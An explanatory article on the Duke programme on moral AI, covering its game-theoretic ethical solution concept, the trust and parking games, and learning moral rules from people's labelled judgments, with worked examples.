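# The Duke programme on moral decision-making in AI: game theory, machine learning and moral philosophy

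## What did the Duke programme set out to do?

The Duke programme on moral AI began at Duke University, in North Carolina, in 2015 to study how to build human moral considerations into the choices of artificial intelligence. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, led it with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the large-scale risks of new technology, provided the first funding. The team sought a general method for many kinds of moral decision, using both game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour, and machine learning, in which programs learn from people's judgments about described cases. Its practical test case was deciding which patient should get a donated kidney.

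### The complaint about consequences

The team wrote on the project's Future of Life Institute grant page, *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, that most AI systems base their decisions solely on consequences. People also care about rights such as privacy, roles such as those within a family, past actions such as promises, and motives and intentions. Nobody had yet built an AI system that combined all of these considerations, and the team proposed to do so.

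Choosing by consequences usually means maximising expected utility. A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is. An action can lead to several outcomes, so its expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, which would give one patient a 90% chance of gaining ten years of life or another a 50% chance of gaining twenty. With years gained as the utility, the totals are 9 and 10, so the kidney goes to the second patient. The totals are the same even if the hospital had already promised the kidney to the first.

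*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), which lays out the team's plan, points out that most people think it immoral to harvest a healthy patient's organs to save two or even five others. Sinnott-Armstrong describes the standard version of this case, known as Transplant, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism. Five hospital patients will die unless each gets a different organ. A sixth person, in for routine tests, happens to be a tissue match for all five, and a surgeon could kill him in secret to save them. If only the number of survivors matters, she should operate, because five people would live instead of one. This holds even if each transplant has only a one-in-four chance of working, since the expected number of survivors would be 5 × 0.25, or 1.25. The usual objection is that counting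 survivors ignores the sixth person's right to life.

Sinnott-Armstrong discusses at length how consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its results, respond to this case. Some accept that the surgeon should operate and distrust the intuition that she shouldn't, arguing that our moral feelings evolved for normal situations and this isn't one. Others count a killing as a worse result than a mere death, so operating may no longer be best. But if the five are dying because someone tried to murder them, operating would result in one killing instead of five, and most people still think the surgeon may not do it. Another response makes value relative to the agent, so that in the surgeon's own decision a killing by her weighs more than killings by other people. This runs into trouble if she wounded the five herself, though intuitions about that variant are less firm.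 Rule consequentialists judge the act by the effects of accepting a general rule, and if doctors were allowed to kill one person to save others, people would be afraid to go to hospital.

The team took a side in an unresolved dispute when it wrote in the grant summary that "consequences are not all there is to morality". The programme doesn't really need that claim. In the 2017 paper the team makes a weaker claim that both sides can accept, which is that *simple* consequentialist approaches can lead to verdicts people find counterintuitive. A consequentialist who wants to forbid the operation still has to tell the machine who would do the killing, who wounded whom and what rule doctors work under, as well as how many people would survive. A believer in rights would want it to have much the same facts.

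### What the team promised, and who was to supply what

FLI gave $200,000, and in the grant summary the team promised a system "capable of making plausible moral judgments and decisions in realistic scenarios". The team also promised that the system would help people improve their own moral judgment, by letting them compare their verdicts with the system's and notice where they had been partial or had overlooked something relevant. These two aims conflict somewhat, because the more faithfully a system copies people's verdicts, the fewer of their mistakes it can expose, unless those mistakes cancel out across many people, as the team hoped.

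The summary also mentions "future highly-advanced AI systems", but Conitzer's aims at the time were more modest. In the interview that *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (Kumar, 2016) draws on, he put human-like AI decades away and said he wanted machines to handle the hard choices people already face. His standard example was a self-driving car that must either crash into the car ahead or veer off and perhaps hurt a pedestrian. He noted that a program can make such trade-offs without superintelligence.

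The grant plan was to draw candidates for *morally relevant features* from moral philosophy. These are properties of an action or a person that people think should affect a moral judgment, such as a broken promise or a patient's age. Surveys in moral psychology would show which features people actually respond to, and machine learning would find more in the data. Researchers would then use game theory and social choice theory to make the features precise and determine how to weigh them against one another when they conflict.

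Machine learning here means training on labelled examples. Researchers describe each case by its features, label it with a person's verdict, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", and run an algorithm that looks for a pattern linking features to verdicts. The result is a classifier, a program that predicts the verdict on a new case from its features.

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what the others do. Its standard picture of a game is a tree, called the *extensive form*, with decision points as nodes, actions as edges and payoffs at the ends. In slides for the 2017 paper, Conitzer and colleagues drew a toy poker game this way. The first player is dealt a king or a jack at random and raises or checks, then the second player calls or folds, and each path ends in a number for what the players win or lose. Getting advice from the tree also requires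 a *solution concept*, a rule for which play of the game to expect or recommend.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine preferences or judgments. The team needed it because people disagree. If respondents split over whether a patient's drinking should count against her, somebody has to pick a rule that combines their answers into one policy, and different rules can give different policies from the same answers.

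### The 2017 paper

Conitzer and colleagues set all this out in a five-page paper in the proceedings of AAAI-17, the February 2017 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It appeared in the "blue sky" track, whose sponsor, the Computing Community Consortium, wanted ideas that might push researchers towards new problems, application domains or methods. That is the right standard for judging the paper, which contains no experiment, trained classifier or new theorem. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge in the closing paragraph that much work remains on both of their proposals.

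The programme's central question is whether every AI application that involves moral decisions needs its own ad hoc rules. Ordinary decisions don't need such rules. For example, Markov decision processes are a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, whatever the choice is about, so a better algorithm for them improves both robot navigation and stock control. Moral decisions had no such common theory. Conitzer and colleagues accept that separate rules for kidney exchanges and for cars might be workable, but they think an AI agent needs a general framework in the long run.

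The team's argument for a general method is mostly historical. They point out that AI has gained a great deal from methods that carry over between applications, and that the idea of maximising expected utility played a key part. But expected utility carries over so well because it leaves users to specify the utilities. A moral method that left users to supply the moral content would be perfectly general, but of little help to anyone who didn't already know what mattered. The team's answer was to look for features abstract enough to turn up everywhere, such as harm, fairness or loyalty, without trying to capture every detail that might matter in one domain. Their example of such a detail is whether a kidney patient once made a large donation to medical research. It is an empirical question whether a feature like fairness, once learned from cases about cars, predicts anything in cases about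 kidneys, and the team had no data on this in 2017.

The paper sets fairly strict requirements for a usable moral theory. The theory must specify which particular actions are right or wrong across a wide range of situations, presumably in quantitative form, rather than give vague general criteria. The machine also needs a language for describing the structure of actions and their morally relevant features, and rules for how those features interact. Conitzer and colleagues say the two fields have to work together because moral philosophers seldom write theories that meet these requirements.

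One route to such a theory is game theory. Games already describe sequences of actions that leave people better or worse off, and people show selfishness, loyalty and trustworthiness in such sequences. But the standard solution concepts assume that each player pursues only a utility fixed in advance. That utility may include concern for others, so these concepts can handle plain altruism, but they handle betrayal badly because what one player owes another can depend on what the other has already done for him. The team therefore wanted new solution concepts. Conitzer had already devised one with Letchford and Jain in 2008, the *ethical solution concept*, which changes players' preferences based on an earlier solution of the same game.

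The other route is to learn from people. Researchers collect descriptions of cases, each labelled with a person's verdict, and train a classifier on them. The slides show the two routes side by side, with the poker tree next to a small decision tree that sorts cases into yes or no using questions about address, criminality and income. The slides and the paper both compare this division with Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's older distinction between top-down approaches, which start from a theory, and bottom-up approaches, which start from examples.

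Conitzer and colleagues thought the machine-learning approach was perhaps more flexible than the game-theoretic one, but they expected each to improve the other. A game-theoretic verdict could become an input to the classifier. For example, if one person lends money to another, who keeps it, researchers could model the case as a game and use an ethical solution concept to reach the verdict "wrong". They would add that verdict to the data as a feature, alongside the size of the loss and other recorded features, and training would determine how much weight it gets. The classifier could also help improve the solution concept. If human judgments keep differing from the game-theoretic verdict, and the classifier can predict the differences from a feature the game leaves out, theorists learn what their concept lacks.

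This division of labour is sensible, but the paper describes it in only a few sentences. It doesn't mention that the first half requires someone to turn each dilemma into a tree with payoffs before the solution concept can be applied. That takes a minute for the money-lending case, but for a family quarrel it would require many moral decisions about which payoffs to assign. The 2008 concept also covered only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened so far, so at the start it could have supplied the extra feature for rather few cases.

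### People and money, 2015 to 2026

FLI announced its grant round on 1 July 2015. It picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project over up to three years (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The Duke grant ran from 2015 to 2018, according to the university's page for Walter Sinnott-Armstrong.

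Kumar lists three lines of work that the team had under way by September 2016: predicting how wrong people would rate an action, asking people when they would rather have a computer decide, and devising ethical solution concepts to test on the "trust game", a standard experiment about repaying trust. Kidneys come up only in the second, as one of several settings.

From 2017 to 2021 the programme also ran through Bass Connections, a Duke scheme in which faculty lead student teams for an academic year. The university's page for Vincent Conitzer lists four such teams. The first, described in Duke Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*, asked people what a kidney exchange algorithm should take into account and revised an existing algorithm accordingly. Rachel Freedman, an undergraduate on the team, became first author of the resulting paper. The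 next year's team, described in Duke Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*, recast the work as problems about pluralism, situations the designers had not foreseen, and whether the public would adopt such a system. The topics changed little. In Duke Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Artificial Intelligence (2020-2021)*, students are still running kidney surveys, playing the trust game and asking whether people or computers should decide.

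A second grant, $205,147 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, funded a project under Schaich Borg from July 2018 to August 2020. The foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* describes the project and shifts the emphasis to the second of the 2015 promises, that algorithms would gather the judgments of many people and help individuals correct their own. In 2015 the team had hoped for systems that would make moral judgments and act on them, but the new description says that algorithms "cannot replace human moral judgment" and that humans must stay in the loop.

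Conitzer left for Carnegie Mellon University in autumn 2022, keeping an adjunct post at Duke. His new laboratory there, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, is funded by $3.5 million in gifts, according to the university's announcement, *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. The lab uses game theory, as the Duke programme did, but to study how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people.

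The moral AI work at Duke continued with funding from OpenAI, which news outlets reported in late 2024. eWeek put the grant at $1 million, for research on algorithms that predict people's moral judgments, and named Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg as the investigators. Duke's record of the grant, *Making Moral AI*, confirms the funder and gives the dates as July 2022 to the end of June 2026. The end date in heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* is a year earlier. Schaich Borg also lists OpenAI among her funders in the slides for *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*. Little about the project was public at the time of the reports, and according to heise online, Sinnott-Armstrong had said he was not allowed to talk about it.

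The three founders wrote one more long work together, *Moral AI: And How We Get There* (2024), a book for general readers. According to its publisher, Penguin, most of the book concerns issues such as privacy, racial equity and autonomous weapons. One chapter covers the old programme. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, the founders criticise purely top-down and purely bottom-up methods, then explain how to combine the two. Their worked example is kidney allocation.

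## How can game theory be changed to express moral reasons?

Conitzer and his co-authors built the game-theoretic half of their 2017 plan around the trust game, an experiment that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995. An experimenter gives player 1 some money, say $100. She can give any part of it to player 2, and the experimenter triples what she gives. Player 2 can then return as much as he likes. If she gives $50, he receives $150, and if he returns $75, she ends with $125.

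Conitzer and colleagues drew a smaller version of this game as a tree, in which player 1 gives only multiples of $50 and player 2 returns only multiples of $100. Player 1's decision is at the top, with one edge for each gift she can make. Each gift of $50 or $100 leads to a decision by player 2. The game can end in seven ways:

| Player 1 gives | Player 2 receives | Player 2 returns | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with |
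|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| $50 | $150 | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| $50 | $150 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| $100 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $100 | $300 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| $100 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

Backward induction starts with player 2, because he moves last. If he cares only about his own money, he returns nothing, whatever he has received. Player 1 can work out that she would end with $50 if she gave $50 and with nothing if she gave $100, so she gives nothing and keeps her $100. The result is (100, 0), with player 1's payoff written first. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one for that player at every point the game could reach. Yet both players would be better off at (150, 50) or (200, 100).

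In experiments, people generally give money in both roles. Behavioural game theorists, who study how people actually play, often explain such departures from game theory's predictions by people's limited ability to calculate. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason here, because the game is so simple. They think many people feel it is wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has chosen to give him something, and that player 1 expects player 2 to feel this way.

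Giving alone doesn't establish this, since a generous person would also give. But other evidence suggests that people respond to how they have been treated. López-Pérez (2008), in *Aversion to norm-breaking*, notes that people in experimental games reciprocate cooperation, often punish unkind players, and usually let earlier events influence their choices. In Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, the economist Iris Bohnet similarly says that people care how an outcome came about as well as what it is. She and Richard Zeckhauser developed the concept of "betrayal aversion" from the older idea that people dislike risk.

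### Why altruism in the payoffs isn't enough

The obvious fix is to put concern for player 1 into player 2's utility. Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021), in *Limited-trust equilibria*, describe a common version, which they credit to Ledyard. It replaces each player's payoff with a mixture:

u′ᵢ = (1 − α) × uᵢ + α × (the sum of all players' payoffs)

Here uᵢ is player *i*'s own payoff, and α runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for one who cares only about the total. With two players, player 2's mixture is u₂ + α × u₁. This changes very little in the trust game. Sending back $100 takes 100 from player 2's mixture and adds only 100α, so he returns nothing if α is below 1 and is indifferent if α is 1.

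Other kinds of altruist do somewhat better. Suppose player 2 thinks that $100 matters more to a person with nothing than to a person with $300. He will then return something after a gift of $100. But after a gift of $50, the two possible outcomes are (50, 150) and (150, 50). These differ only in who gets which amount, so an impartial altruist has no reason to prefer either, and even a slight preference for himself will make him keep the money.

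The underlying problem is that this kind of altruist considers only how much money each player ends up with. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin, gives $50 to one person and $150 to another, and lets the richer one pass $100 to the poorer one. The possible outcomes are again (50, 150) and (150, 50), so if player 2's utility depends only on the final amounts, he has to act the same way here as in the trust game. But the winner of a coin toss owes the loser nothing in particular, whereas player 2 in the trust game has $150 only because player 1 took a risk on him.

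Conitzer and colleagues describe what is missing as betrayal. Player 1 knowingly puts player 2 in a position where he can either benefit both of them or benefit himself even more while significantly hurting her. The second choice seems wrong. To say whether keeping the money hurts player 1, we need to know what she would have had if she hadn't trusted player 2, which we find by solving the game. So we have to judge what the players owe each other while solving the game, rather than first deciding how much they care about each other, writing this into the payoffs, and then solving.

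Mathematically, payoffs can express all of this. Only one path leads to each ending of a game tree, so the modeller can lower player 2's utility at every ending where he has betrayed someone. But the modeller then has to decide by hand which endings are betrayals and how bad each one is. The team wanted a method that would work this out from the structure of the game, so that it could be used on games nobody had judged yet.

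Murray and colleagues also object that, under altruistic payoffs, a player who would give up €1 so that someone else gains €2 must also give up €100 so that someone else gains €200. In a large group, even a small α can make people sacrifice everything. They instead set a limit, δ, on how much each player gives up in any one game compared with the selfish choice. Within this limit, the player chooses whatever makes the total payoff largest. In simulations with randomly generated games, two players with the same modest limit each gained about δ per game on average.

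Murray and colleagues see this behaviour as an investment in future favours, like giving up a bus seat to an injured stranger. That may explain a lot of everyday kindness, but it isn't the same as owing somebody something. After a gift of $100 in the trust game, the players' total is $300 whatever player 2 returns, so the limited-trust rule allows him to return anything up to δ but gives him no reason to.

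### The ethical solution concept

*An "Ethical" Game-Theoretic Solution Concept for Two-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, 2008) presents a way for game theory to express moral reasons. It applies to perfect-information games, such as chess, in which nothing is hidden from either player. The method starts from the selfish solution and then solves the game repeatedly on the assumption that the players can trust each other. The paper defines the solution concept by two algorithms, proves that they are equivalent, and gives a fast implementation of one of them.

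The steps below follow the summary of the concept that Conitzer and colleagues gave in 2017:

1. Solve the game by backward induction and note what each player gets.
2. Change the players' preferences. Player 2 now wants player 1 to get at least what she got in the previous solution, unless this would leave him with less than he himself got in it. Player 1's preferences change in the same way.
3. Solve the game again with the new preferences, and return to step 2 with the new solution.

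The 2017 summary leaves a few details open. On the natural reading, a player who can meet the new condition in several ways chooses the one that gives him the highest payoff, a player who can't meet it acts selfishly, and the process stops when the solution no longer changes.

The simplest example is the "parking game" from the 2017 slides by Conitzer and colleagues. Player 1 is waiting for a parking spot, and her car is blocking player 2. If she keeps waiting, the payoffs are (3, 0). If she moves aside, player 2 can drive past, which gives (4, 1), or steal the spot, which gives (0, 3).

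A selfish player 2 would steal the spot, because stealing gives him 3 and driving past gives him only 1. Player 1 expects this and waits, so the first solution is (3, 0). Player 2 now wants player 1 to get at least 3, provided that he gets at least 0 himself. He would therefore drive past, which meets both conditions, rather than steal, which doesn't. Player 1 can then move aside, and the new solution is (4, 1). In the next round, player 2 wants player 1 to get at least 4, provided that he gets at least 1 himself. Driving past still meets both conditions, so the process stops.

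The trust game takes longer to settle:

| Round | What player 2 wants | He returns after $50 | He returns after $100 | Player 1 gives | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As much money as possible | $0 | $0 | $0 | (100, 0) |
| 2 | At least $100 for her and $0 for himself | $100 | $100 | $50 | (150, 50) |
| 3 | At least $150 for her and $50 for himself | $100 | $200 | $100 | (200, 100) |
| 4 | At least $200 for her and $100 for himself | $0 | $200 | $100 | (200, 100) |

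In round 2, player 2 has to make sure that player 1 doesn't lose by trusting him, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as wanting her to get back at least what she gave. If she gave $50, he has to return $100, because he can't return $50. She comes out ahead with $150, so she gives $50. This raises the standard for round 3, where player 2 has to return $200 after a gift of $100. Player 1 then does best by giving everything. In round 4, player 2 would keep the money after a gift of only $50, because he could not get her to $200, but she has no reason to give so little.

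The same procedure gives a different answer for the coin toss. Player 1 makes no decision there, so the first solution is that player 2 keeps his $150. In the next round he wants at least $50 for her and at least $150 for himself, so he still keeps it. The final amounts he chooses between are the same as after a gift of $50 in the trust game, but he owes player 1 something only in the trust game. This difference is the strongest point in favour of the concept, because altruism based only on final amounts cannot produce it.

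The split of $200 and $100 depends on the size of the steps. Suppose player 2 can return multiples of $50. In round 2 he then returns $50 after a gift of $50 and $100 after a gift of $100. Player 1 ends with $100 whatever she does, so she is indifferent. If she keeps her money, the process stays at (100, 0). If she gives it all, the result is (100, 200), and player 2 keeps the whole gain. The same thing happens in the original game, where players can give and return any amount. Under the rule, player 1 doesn't lose by trusting player 2, but she isn't entitled to a fair share of what her trust produces.

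Conitzer and colleagues did not include a rule for such ties in their summary. Ties matter because, as Megiddo (2023) explains in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, a choice that makes no difference to one player can make a large difference to another, who may then act in a way that affects the first. Megiddo therefore proposes settling ties by considering the other players' utilities, and one of his proposals is a form of tit-for-tat. If player 1 settled her tie by what is best for player 2, she would give him the full $100.

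Another limitation is that player 1 has to know that player 2 is ethical. If she moves aside in the parking game and he is selfish, she gets 0 instead of 3. If he would drive past with probability *p*, moving aside gives her 4*p* on average, so she should do it only if *p* is above three quarters. In the trust game with $100 steps, player 1 gains on average by giving everything if the probability that player 2 returns $200 is above one half. But if player 1 doesn't know player 2's character, the game is one of imperfect information, which the 2008 concept doesn't cover.

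The same difficulty appears in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), where a character called the Foole argues that it can be reasonable to break a promise once the other person has kept theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) presents this as a game tree much like that of the trust game. Claudia and Laura have exchanged promises, and Claudia has to act first. If she suspects that Laura agrees with the Foole, she won't keep her promise. Laura then won't keep hers either, and both do worse than if they had kept their promises.

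Many philosophers have tried to show that the Foole is wrong about what is rational. Letchford, Conitzer and Jain instead change what player 2 wants, and he keeps faith for that reason. Their concept therefore describes how decent people would play, but it gives a selfish person no reason to become decent. This is less of a problem for the team than for philosophers, because the designer of a machine can choose its preferences.

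Cooperation in a game doesn't always come from ethics. Fourny (2014) proposes the "perfect prediction equilibrium", in which all players know the solution of the game and the reasoning behind it. Fourny proves that there is always exactly one such solution and that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the parking game, player 1 wouldn't move aside if she foresaw that player 2 would steal, so he gets past only if he is going to drive on. He can therefore reach (4, 1) without feeling any obligation, because player 1 can predict what he will do.

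### What a game tree leaves out

Under the 2008 concept, the previous solution determines what each player owes the other. This works in the parking game because player 1 had a fair claim to wait for the spot, but nothing in the tree establishes that claim. If we subtract 3 from all of player 2's payoffs, the endings become (3, −3), (4, −2) and (0, 0). Every comparison a player makes stays the same, and so does the solution.

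These numbers could describe a racketeer and a shopkeeper. The racketeer can smash up the shop, which gains him a reputation worth 3 and leaves the shopkeeper with −3. Or he can hold off, and the shopkeeper can then pay him, giving (4, −2), or refuse, giving (0, 0). By the rule as the team summarised it in 2017, the shopkeeper ought to pay, because if he refuses, the racketeer ends up with less than he would have got by smashing up the shop. Most people would say that the shopkeeper owes him nothing. To reach that answer, we would need to record what each player has a right to, as well as what each could get.

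Conitzer and colleagues give another example of something the tree leaves out. A runaway train will kill player 2, who is standing on the track, unless player 1 switches it to another track, where it will kill player 3. Players 2 and 3 are both innocent. In the slides, the payoffs are (0, −100, 0) if player 1 does nothing and (0, 0, −100) if she switches the train. Many philosophers, and many other people, think that switching it would be wrong, because player 1 would be doing harm instead of allowing it.

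The tree can't express this difference, because it is symmetric. If we swap players 2 and 3 and swap the two actions, we get the same tree. The edge labels, such as "do nothing", aren't formally part of the game. So any solution concept that uses only the tree and treats players 2 and 3 alike gives no reason to prefer either action.

The team suggests adding a little information to the tree. The modeller would mark one action as "passive" at every information set, which is a decision point or a group of decision points that the player can't tell apart. In the train case, the passive action would be leaving the train alone. The two actions would then be formally different, so a solution concept could treat them differently.

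It still needs a rule for doing so. Suppose we count harm from an active choice as *w* times as bad as harm from a passive one. With one person on each track, player 1 should leave the train alone whenever *w* is greater than 1. If the train is heading for five people and there is one person on the other track, most people think it is permissible to switch the train, so *w* has to be below 5. The surgeon's choice in the Transplant case has the same tree, with five deaths or one, and the same label, but *w* has to be above 5 to forbid the operation. No value of *w* can give both of the usual verdicts, and neither can any other rule that uses only the payoffs and the passive label.

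The label can also be hard to assign. Someone who does nothing can still be doing harm rather than allowing it. If a car is already heading towards a pedestrian and the driver keeps still, he kills her. For a machine, what counts as doing nothing can depend on its design. One railway system might leave trains on their track unless it receives a command, while another diverts them automatically unless a controller intervenes. A controller who did nothing would kill player 2 in the first system and player 3 in the second. The morality of the case probably doesn't depend on which default an engineer chose.

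The label is still useful in the original train case, where people can agree on which action is passive even if they disagree about whether that matters. There the label records a fact, and the moral question is left to the solution concept. In disputed cases, such as whether a doctor who turns off a ventilator is killing a patient or allowing him to die, people may well choose the label to fit the verdict they already have, and the method would then only return that verdict.

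Conitzer and colleagues mention desert, or what a person deserves, as another possible addition. If a player deserves something because of what he did earlier in the game, a solution concept like the 2008 one might account for it. But a player may be a convicted criminal whose crime isn't part of the game. The modeller could extend the game tree backwards to include the crime, but this usually adds the victim as a player, and the 2008 concept allows only two players. It is also unclear how far back the tree would have to go, since the crime may have been a response to something earlier.

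The slides raise the same problem for roles and relationships, with the example of choosing between saving one's own patient and saving someone else's. As with the train, the payoffs can be the same for both choices, but labelling one as passive doesn't help because both are active. A modeller could treat the doctor's duty as a kind of promise by adding an earlier move in which she took on the patient. This is harder for a family, because a child never agreed to have these parents. Another question in the slides is whether a moral system should respond to framing, meaning how a problem is worded.

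All of these additions are possible in principle, but each makes the method less general and requires the modeller to make more moral decisions before anyone solves the game.

### What became of the game-theoretic route

In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues said they wanted to extend the 2008 concept to more players and to imperfect information, and to define other solution concepts for other ethical concerns. None of these steps is straightforward. With three players, for example, player 2 might be able to repay player 1 only by taking money from player 3, a conflict the two-player rule doesn't cover. With imperfect information, player 2 may not know whether player 1 meant to trust him or gave him the money by mistake. As the team describes betrayal, player 2 can betray player 1 only if player 1 *knowingly* put him in that position.

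There is little sign that the group carried out this work, although Duke students were still playing the trust game in 2020–2021. Duke University's *Publications of Vincent Conitzer* lists no later title that extends the 2008 paper among his journal articles and book chapters up to 2024 or his conference papers from 2020 to 2024. The moral AI papers in those years are mostly about surveys, kidneys and other medical decisions.

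Other researchers have also formalised moral ideas in games, with somewhat different aims. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2021) uses logic to define a dilemma. An agent faces a dilemma between several statements if she is forced to consciously choose which of them will be true. In the train case, the statements would be "player 2 dies" and "player 3 dies". Naumov and Yew show that this idea can't be reduced to an earlier logical definition of blameworthiness. They also give axioms for games with perfect information, covering dilemmas with a limit on how much the agent can sacrifice. The axioms are sound and complete, so they prove all the general truths about such dilemmas and nothing false. One can use this logic to state precisely that player 1 faces a dilemma, but not to work out what she should do.

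*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) takes another approach to cooperation, in which the players keep their own objectives and changes in their situation lead them to cooperate. If they meet repeatedly, for example, each has a reason to behave well now so that the other will cooperate later. They can also disarm in small steps, each checking that the other has given up an option before giving up its own next one.

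Some of these methods are possible only for software. Two programs might be able to read each other's code before they act. In the simplest version, each program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, because the other owner's program would then not cooperate. Oesterheld's more robust version cooperates with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does.

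These methods deal with a problem that the ethical solution concept left open. If player 1 in the parking game could read player 2's program, she would know whether it was safe to move aside. But the methods don't express moral reasons. A program that cooperates only because the other side can read its code is not acting on any obligation, and it has no reason to behave well towards somebody who can't read it.

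Conitzer and Oesterheld also show why giving AI agents nearly the right values might not be enough to ensure a good outcome. In one of their examples, two agents provide a service together, and its quality is determined by the lower of their two contributions. Both care almost entirely about this quality, but each also has a slight incentive to contribute a little less than the other. Each therefore undercuts the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to provide the lowest possible quality. Designers would therefore still have to study how the agents interact.

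The hope that game theory would transform ethics is much older than the Duke programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Richard Braithwaite as the first professional philosopher to formally apply game theory to an ethical problem, in a 1954 lecture. Braithwaite thought it might change moral philosophy as much as statistics had changed the social sciences. That hasn't happened, although game theory has become an important tool in the field. The philosopher Patrick Suppes was more cautious, writing in *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles* that he found it difficult to devise any general ethical rules even for simple two-person games.

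By 2023 Conitzer had come to a similar view. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, he compares ethics with other kinds of reasoning. Logic, probability and game theory have precise mathematical frameworks, which have made it possible to prove theorems by computer, monitor nuclear tests and play poker at a superhuman level. Moral reasoning has no broadly accepted framework, and Conitzer thinks it unlikely that we will find one soon, though he gives reasons why machines may have to make moral decisions anyway. He adds in a footnote that frameworks for a single ethical issue, such as the 2008 solution concept, may be more likely to succeed but will necessarily be of limited use.

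## How would a system learn right and wrong from labelled judgments?

Conitzer and colleagues only outlined the machine-learning half of their 2017 plan, in which a classifier learns from people's judgments about particular cases. A small invented example shows how the steps fit together.

### From five cases to a rule

Suppose researchers choose three features: whether an act harms someone, whether it breaks a promise, and whether the person affected agreed to it. They write five cases and get one respondent's verdict on each:

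| Case | Harm? | Broken promise? | Agreed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A boxer hits his opponent in a match | Yes | No | Yes | Not wrong |
| 2. A woman cancels a lunch after her friend says she doesn't mind | No | Yes | Yes | Not wrong |
| 3. A man trips a stranger for fun | Yes | No | No | Wrong |
| 4. A woman reveals a secret she promised to keep, but nobody is hurt | No | Yes | No | Wrong |
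| 5. A man breaks his promise to repay a loan, and the lender can't pay her rent | Yes | Yes | No | Not wrong |

A decision tree is a series of questions about the features that ends in a verdict. To build one, an algorithm tries each feature as the first question and counts how many labels the resulting rule gets wrong. It makes at least two mistakes if it sorts the cases by harm or by promises, but only one if it sorts them by agreement. So if the researchers allow a single question, the learned rule is that an act is wrong unless the person affected agreed to it.

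By this rule it was wrong not to repay the loan, although the respondent labelled it "not wrong", so the rule contradicts one of the examples it was trained on. Conitzer and colleagues expected this and thought it could be an advantage, because some labels will be mistakes.

A larger tree could fit all five labels by also checking for harm and broken promises. But if the person affected hasn't agreed, that tree forbids harming her and forbids breaking a promise to her, yet allows doing both at once, which hardly anyone believes is right. Learning algorithms therefore often allow a few mistakes in exchange for a simpler rule. Conitzer shows a similar compromise in *Social Choice for Moral AI*, for choices between two patients. A separate rule fits each respondent perfectly, but the best single rule for all of them gets two labels wrong.

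The overruled label may be reasonable. Perhaps the respondent assumed that the lender had earlier cheated the man out of the same amount, but the table has no column for what the lender had done. These five rows aren't enough for the algorithm to distinguish a mistaken label from a missing feature, so the researchers would have to ask the respondent or collect more cases.

The last step is to apply the rule to new cases. In the Transplant case, the surgeon would kill a patient who hasn't agreed, so the rule forbids the operation, which most people also judge wrong. But a police officer who arrests a violent man also harms someone who hasn't agreed, so the rule forbids the arrest too. More labelled cases would reveal this mistake, but the system can learn only from the features people chose at the start, so to correct it the researchers would also have to record something like whether the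 man was a danger to others.

### Where the features were to come from

The team's main philosophical source for features was Bernard Gert's book *Common Morality* (2004). Gert thought people share a moral system they can use without being able to describe it, much as they use the grammar of their language. His features are the answers to ten questions about an act that breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against deceiving people.

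Some of these answers concern the consequences of the act and its alternatives. Others, such as those in Gert's *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* (2011), concern how the person breaking the rule is related to the person affected, and what the affected person wants and believes. They also cover whether the violation is intentional or merely done knowingly, and whether the situation is an emergency of a kind people are unlikely to plan for.

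Many of these questions have factual answers, which makes them suitable for a machine. But for Gert, listing the features is only the first of two steps. The second is to estimate what would happen if everyone knew this kind of violation was allowed, and compare that with what would happen if everyone knew it wasn't. The Duke plan in effect keeps Gert's list and replaces his second step with a classifier. The machine doesn't have to predict how a whole society would react, but Gert's reason for accepting the verdict no longer applies.

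Gert also thinks that informed and impartial people can agree on all the features of a case and still disagree about what to do. They may, for example, rank the harms differently or disagree about whether a fetus has the same protection as an adult. Two respondents would then give opposite labels to identical rows of the table, and no rule based on those columns could match both.

The psychological source was moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into a few broad concerns. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Later researchers added others, including liberty.

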